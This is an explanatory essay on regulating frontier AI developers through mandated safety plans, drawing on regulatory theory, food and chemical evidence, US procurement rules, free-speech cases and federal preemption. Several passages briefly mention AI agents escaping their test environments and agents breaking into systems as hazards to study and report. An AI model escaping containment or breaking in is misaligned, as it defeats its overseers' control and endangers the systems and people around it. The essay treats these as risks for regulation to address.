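California's suit against OpenAI is about how the company tested its models, not what the models told people. Most duties in safety frameworks are also procedural. Governments began regulating food processors and chemical plants this way decades ago, so there is a theory of when the approach works and some evidence on whether it does.

### Plans, technologies and results

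*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that a regulator can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its results appear. A government that wants less salmonella in chicken could order every plant to install a certain chilling machine. It could set a limit on salmonella in the finished meat and let plants decide how to meet it. Or it could require each plant to work out where contamination might happen, write a plan to prevent it, and record whether staff follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer call the third approach management-based regulation. SB 53 and most of the EU Code are clear examples of it.

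Requiring a particular technology works best when firms are alike and change slowly, since one solution can then suit them all. Requiring a particular result works when the government can measure it cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based regulation when neither condition holds. Firms know more than officials about how their own operations could go wrong, and this kind of regulation requires them to use that knowledge.

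But a firm that finds a hazard may have to pay to remove it, so it may prefer not to look. The paper models this as two decisions. Before it plans, the firm estimates:

expected gain from planning = expected payoff from carrying out the plan − cost of making the plan

Once a firm has a plan, it knows the actual payoff and decides whether to go ahead. Planning sometimes turns up changes that pay for themselves, even when it looked like a waste of money beforehand. In those cases, the government only has to make firms plan. Massachusetts law, for example, requires firms to look for ways to reduce their use of toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to adopt any. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities carried out at least some of the projects they had found. If carrying out the plan would lose the firm money, the government has to enforce that step as well.

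Requiring firms to carry out their plans, but not to make any, can backfire because some will stop planning. Suppose Birch, the invented company with the two similar models, is considering a $1 million study of how its agents might escape their test environment. It sees a 10 per cent chance of finding an improvement worth $20 million to it, so the expected payoff before the study's cost is $2 million and the study is worth doing. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the study reveals a danger the law would make Birch fix for $30 million. The expected payoff falls to minus $1 million (0.1 × $20 million − 0.1 × $30 million), so Birch is better off not doing the study.

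Coglianese and Lazer think the government usually has to enforce both steps. SB 53 does this by requiring a company to write a framework and then follow it. But Birch could still write a framework that doesn't call for the study.

### How well frontier AI fits the theory

Nobody can measure in advance how much a model adds to the chance of a catastrophe, so a rule about results would mostly apply after one had happened. This favours management-based regulation for the risks that safety frameworks cover, but not for everything AI systems do. For example, anyone with an account could check whether Grok would undress a person in a photo, so a ban on that output was practical, and the EU adopted one.

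Frontier developers are also few and use similar methods, unlike the more than 25,000 American workplaces covered by one federal chemical-safety rule. The developers' similarity might make a technology standard suitable, but Coglianese and Lazer also consider change over time, and AI changes so fast that a required test could be useless within a year.

Agencies often don't approve plans in advance because they have too many sites to cover, but this reason is weaker for AI because there are only a handful of large frontier developers. In the early 2000s, Canada approved fish processors' safety plans beforehand, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had less money for the work, checked them later. A state could review every frontier developer's framework before it took effect, but California, New York and Illinois don't require this.

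The theory also assumes that the regulator can tell a good plan from a bad one, which is the assumption frontier AI fits least well. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they could judge only whether staff followed the plant's hazard plan, not whether the plan was sound. When the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Those 47 were fewer than 1 per cent of all plants and may not have been typical. California has no inspectors inside AI companies, and SB 53 doesn't give officials the power to examine models. The European Commission is in a better position because it can test models itself.

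### Evidence from chemicals and food

By the 1990s, fourteen American states had laws that made manufacturers plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) tested whether the laws worked by comparing changes in toxic releases at plants in those states with changes at plants elsewhere, using data on about 31,000 plants. Releases fell by roughly 30 per cent more at plants under the planning laws, but the difference faded after about six years. It may have faded because plants had found the cheap improvements in their first few plans.

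Massachusetts partly credited its law with an 87 per cent fall in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999, but Coglianese and Lazer note that many New England states without such laws also did better than the national average. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also used differences in when states acted, and it too found that pollution-prevention programmes could reduce releases. However, plants report their own releases, so part of any fall found in these studies could be a change in reporting.

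Food safety offers a more direct measure of harm. The FDA requires juice makers to identify the hazards in their process, write a plan to control them and follow it. Minor and Parrett (2017) studied illness data from 1998 to 2008 with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. Because the rule took effect in stages from 2002, they couldn't determine from these data whether the benefit lasted beyond the first few years.

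The plans may not explain all of the improvement. A critic in the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* argues that pasteurisation was the real solution. The rule also regulates results, requiring juice makers to cut the most important germ by a factor of 100,000, which heating achieves easily. The juice study is therefore evidence for a plan combined with a measurable target, and the American AI laws have no such target.

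For meat and poultry, USDA similarly introduced hazard plans and limits on salmonella at the same time. Salmonella then fell by about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the fall either rule caused.

Planning duties can also be harder to enforce than visible standards. *Was It Something I Ate?*, a study of the FDA's seafood programme, found that the threat of inspection made firms significantly more likely to meet sanitation standards but had no statistically significant effect on whether they complied with the hazard-plan rules. An inspector can see a dirty floor at once, but needs time and expertise to notice a hazard missing from a plan.

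This evidence is limited, but it shows that making firms plan can reduce harm for several years. Emissions and food poisoning happen often enough to count, so firms and regulators could see whether a plan was working. AI developers can count escaped agents or successful attacks on their safeguards, but they have no yearly figure for the catastrophes they want to prevent. Their models also change much more than a juice factory does. Developers might therefore keep finding new problems through new plans for longer than six years, or their old plans might go out of date sooner.

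### From a pledge to a statute

Governments can use more or less force to get companies to manage their risks. The lightest method is a voluntary pledge with no penalty for breaking it, such as the one made in Seoul.

In October 2023, the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, launched a questionnaire that gives companies a common format for reporting how they apply the code. Its seven sections cover topics such as how companies identify risks, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies that have answered it.

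The OECD publishes companies' answers to a standard template but doesn't grade them or fine anyone for a poor one. The main benefit is that readers can compare different companies' answers to the same questions and notice which are vague. The template would be more useful if a regulator could check the answers.

The government enforces purchasing conditions through its contracts. A company that sells to the government has to meet the conditions or risk losing the business, but it can avoid them by refusing to sell. A statute applies whether or not a company wants government customers, and it can bring fines. But a statute has to pass a legislature, whereas officials can write purchasing conditions themselves. Purchasing conditions can therefore control a model's outputs more closely than a statute could, and with less public debate.

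### The "unbiased AI" order

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", prohibits models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". It also prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

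OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president. Since the guidance appeared on 11 December 2025, new contracts for language models have had to include terms on the two principles. At a minimum, agencies must ask the vendor for:

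- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask about the model's standing instructions, its content filters, and any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign law. It can also request the results of bias tests, and OMB suggests matched pairs of political prompts as one method. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it, and it doesn't bind agencies when they buy national security systems.

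This can be read as a process rule with a political title. Leading developers already publish most of the minimum documents. OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where possible, and to end a contract for default only if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. Because the rule exempts judgements that users can readily see, a vendor can do a lot to comply by disclosing its instructions to the model. Hickok (2026) finds the guidance too lenient in some ways, because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts.

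The other reading starts from the order's aim of changing what models say. Agencies have to give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles, so a single answer can start the process that ends a contract. A vendor that wants to keep its federal business will look for answers that might offend officials and train the model not to give them. It may do this without being ordered to, and because "ideological dogma" is vague, the vendor will probably go further than it needs to.

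What counts as a breach helps show whether OMB's guidance governs procedures or outputs. A vendor loses its contract for refusing to fix a problem, so the guidance is closer to a process rule. But the problem is a biased answer, and the agency decides what counts as biased.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has proposed something much closer to an output rule. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the March and June 2026 drafts. The March draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that a model followed the principles, while the June draft required them to "ensure" it. The government could test models without warning, using benchmarks that it would have to reveal only if it punished a contractor for bias. A contractor that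 lost its contract for bias could also have to pay reasonable costs of decommissioning the system, up to a cap set in advance.

A contractor could breach this clause because of an answer to a question it had never seen, even if it had documented everything and corrected every problem it knew about. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), the requirements would also apply to developers who have no direct contract with the government. GSA took comments until 3 August.

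The March draft would also have weakened companies' own safeguards by letting the government use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barring the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. A company would have had to choose between applying its usage policy to all customers alike and selling to the government. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) links these provisions to a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which Anthropic had objected to a similar condition. The government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and GSA removed it from its contract programmes. GSA dropped both provisions in June.

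The government has to decide what it is buying, so an agency that wants a tool to summarise tax law can reasonably reject one that gets the law wrong or lectures its staff. But developers usually build one model for everyone. If retraining that model is cheaper than maintaining a federal version, federal officials' preferences will shape answers for people who never deal with the government. Agencies could reduce this risk by changing the instructions given to their own copy, which OMB's guidance allows.

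### When forced disclosure counts as compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how far a government can control what people and companies say, and it also protects their right to say nothing. A law that requires a developer to publish a document compels it to speak, so a court may have to decide whether the requirement is constitutional.

Whether a government can make a company disclose something depends mainly on what the company has to say. Under a 1985 Supreme Court case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a government can usually require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and must not be unduly burdensome. If the law instead makes a company express an opinion on a controversial subject, courts usually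 apply strict scrutiny. The government usually loses under that test, which requires it to show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that no less restrictive law would work.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* shows how a transparency law can go beyond governing procedures. A 2022 California law made large social media companies report to the attorney general on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about them. In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that X was likely to win its challenge to this requirement. The judges reasoned that a company can't define hate speech without taking a position on a contested question. They suggested that California could have asked whether a company moderated a category without making it define the category. The state later settled and agreed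 not to enforce that part of the law.

The month before, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a requirement closer to a safety framework. California had required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. The court held that this probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about harmful speech and then act as censors for the state. A procedural duty to assess risk can therefore still be open to a First Amendment challenge, depending on which risk companies must assess.

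xAI is now testing how these principles apply to AI. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used. xAI argues that the law is too vague, compels it to speak, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), the company told the court that enforcement would "gut the AI industry".

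In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him as criticising xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals". He didn't find that the law was constitutional, and MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would succeed, which is less than the likelihood it needed to show. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the free-speech group's brief of 22 July, in which the group asks the court to apply a relaxed test to laws that require accurate information about commercial products. The two sides were still filing briefs in August.

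If the Ninth Circuit treats facts about training data as ordinary product information, most framework duties will seem more likely to survive a free speech challenge. If it sides with xAI on free speech, states may have to defend even basic disclosures under a stricter test. The court could also decide the case on trade secrets, but that would matter much less for safety frameworks because SB 53 already lets companies redact trade secrets from them.

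Some duties carry more risk than others. The table ranks them by how closely they resemble the cases so far. The ranking is a judgement, and no court has decided it.

| Duty | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a published safety framework | Lower | Governs how the company acts, not what it says |
| Tell a regulator about stolen weights or an escaped agent | Lower | Asks mainly for facts, and the report is confidential |
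| Publish which tests were run and the results | Lower to moderate | Mostly factual, though developers may dispute what a test measures |
| Publish an assessment of catastrophic risk | Moderate | Requires predictions and judgements on a debated subject |
| Explain how a model handles hateful or political content | Higher | Very close to the reports in *X Corp. v. Bonta* |

California can argue that assessing whether a model could help build a biological weapon is about physical danger, not offensive opinions. This distinction is strong, but it would be weaker if a state copied the EU Code and made companies assess "harmful manipulation", because deciding which persuasion is harmful involves judging speech.

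The government has more freedom as a customer than as a lawmaker. It can choose a product partly for its content, as it does with textbooks. But in 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't require groups that took federal AIDS funding to adopt its position on prostitution as their own. By the same logic, the "unbiased AI" rules are easier to defend if they cover only the version an agency buys than if a vendor can comply only by changing its product for everyone. Courts haven't settled how far a chatbot's answers count as protected speech.

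### Paper plans and weak promises

A company can write an excellent plan and ignore it. Coglianese and Lazer describe worries that food firms would falsify their records or leave out hazards that inspectors were unlikely to find. Regulators use this kind of regulation because some hazards are understood only by the firm, but those hazards are also the easiest to hide. Audits and whistleblower protections help with false records but do little about a hazard that the company deliberately left unrecorded, so a regulator also needs technical staff who can ask why a plan doesn't mention it.

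Companies might also settle on equally weak frameworks. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, has made one of the better-known arguments for accepting that risk. In an October 2024 Time article, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for developers to disclose dangerous capabilities, the goals they train models to follow, and their arguments that a model is safe. The two disagreed about how much regulation AI needs but agreed that the public should know more. Ball later praised SB 53's drafters for their restraint.

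Ball defends this kind of law by arguing that nobody yet knows which safety methods will work, so a statute shouldn't prescribe them. Disclosure has value under almost any view of the risks, and it gives legislators the evidence they need to write a stricter law later. This is a persuasive case for starting with transparency but a weaker one for requiring nothing more, because the Hugging Face incident has already shown that a company's testing environment can fail. A legislature could require secure testing environments without specifying how to build them.

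A minimum standard might also do more than fines to keep frameworks from weakening. The juice rule let firms choose their methods but not their target. For AI, a comparable target might be that outside testers cannot get detailed weapons instructions from a model within a set number of hours. Such a rule would govern outputs, but only a narrow and dangerous kind. It would need regular revision as attackers improved.

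### Costs for small firms and pressure on content

Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over more revenue, so regulation often favours them. The framework laws mostly avoid this by applying the full duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up approaching that threshold would still have to prepare for them, and might pay more if every state had different rules. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, warns that inconsistent state laws could lead some small services to leave states where compliance is too difficult.

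Purchasing conditions create a larger problem for small firms. Under GSA's proposed clause, a small contractor would have to ensure that another company's model was unbiased, although it couldn't retrain the model or inspect most of its training. The developer might not know that the contractor was using the model for government work. A large developer could negotiate with GSA directly. It would be fairest to place each duty on the firm that can carry it out. GSA moved in this direction in June by writing separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers, but the main contractor still carries much of the responsibility.

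Procedural rules can also influence content indirectly. If an official who dislikes a company's politics can demand to see its filters, instructions and bias tests, the company may change its model to avoid the next demand. A later administration with the opposite view of what counts as "ideological dogma" could ask the same questions about it, and a state could use questions about "misinformation" in the same way.

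Governments can reduce this pressure by limiting mandatory disclosures to severe physical, financial and security harms, and by publishing the standard before they test anyone against it. SB 53 does reasonably well on the first point because it defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, injuries and property damage. GSA's undisclosed benchmarks fail on the second. Some influence on answers is unavoidable, since a company that must guard against biological weapons will make its model refuse some biology questions. But anyone can read the law and see which questions those are likely to be, which isn't possible with a secret test for bias.

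### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments require AI developers to buy oversight from a government-licensed private regulator. The government would set the required outcomes, and the private regulators would write detailed rules to achieve them, inspect their clients, and compete on cost and quality. The government would then check whether the regulators had achieved those outcomes and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

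Licensed private regulators would help with the shortage of expertise because they could pay more than a state agency. They could also change their rules faster. California's voluntary scheme for verification organisations borrows part of this idea, but these organisations mainly examine and report, whereas a licensed regulator would have authority over its client.

Competition could also push standards down, because developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, just as they do with auditors. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring outcomes, but Coglianese and Lazer recommend regulating plans when outcomes are hard to measure. If officials can't tell whether a developer has reduced the chance of a catastrophe, they can't easily tell whether its private regulator has. The proposal would work better for harms that officials can count, such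 as successful break-ins by a company's agents or failures of its safeguards under attack. Clark's company would also be a customer in this market, which is a reason to want strong government oversight of the private regulators.

### Whether Congress will override the states

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. If Congress preempted the state laws on safety frameworks, companies might have to follow one national standard, or they might face almost no requirements until Congress passed a replacement.

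In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, objected that neither the president nor an agency has the authority to cancel state laws. None of these measures is a statute, so the state framework laws remain in place unless a court blocks them.

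Congress is considering a bill that could restrict state AI laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described the House proposal in June, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as the FRONTIER Act in July. According to Broadband Breakfast, states could no longer place "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosing risks, hiring outside auditors or reporting incidents. These duties are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on whether "new" spared duties those states had already enacted. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who has proposed his own framework law, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

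The bill's prospects changed after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revision with "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it was more protective than the federal one. Politico reported that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new version would also add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors. The new Congress meets in January, and the president could still veto any bill it passes.

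A floor would prevent a weak federal law from replacing strong state laws, but it would leave companies with several sets of rules. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. New York gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents and California gives them 15 days, but only California's act protects whistleblowers. If a federal law had a five-day deadline and some protection for whistleblowers, a court that compared whole statutes might keep one state's law and strike down the other's. A court that compared them clause by clause could keep New York's deadline and California's whistleblower rules. By the end of November Trahan hadn't published the full text, so companies couldn't tell which method she intended.
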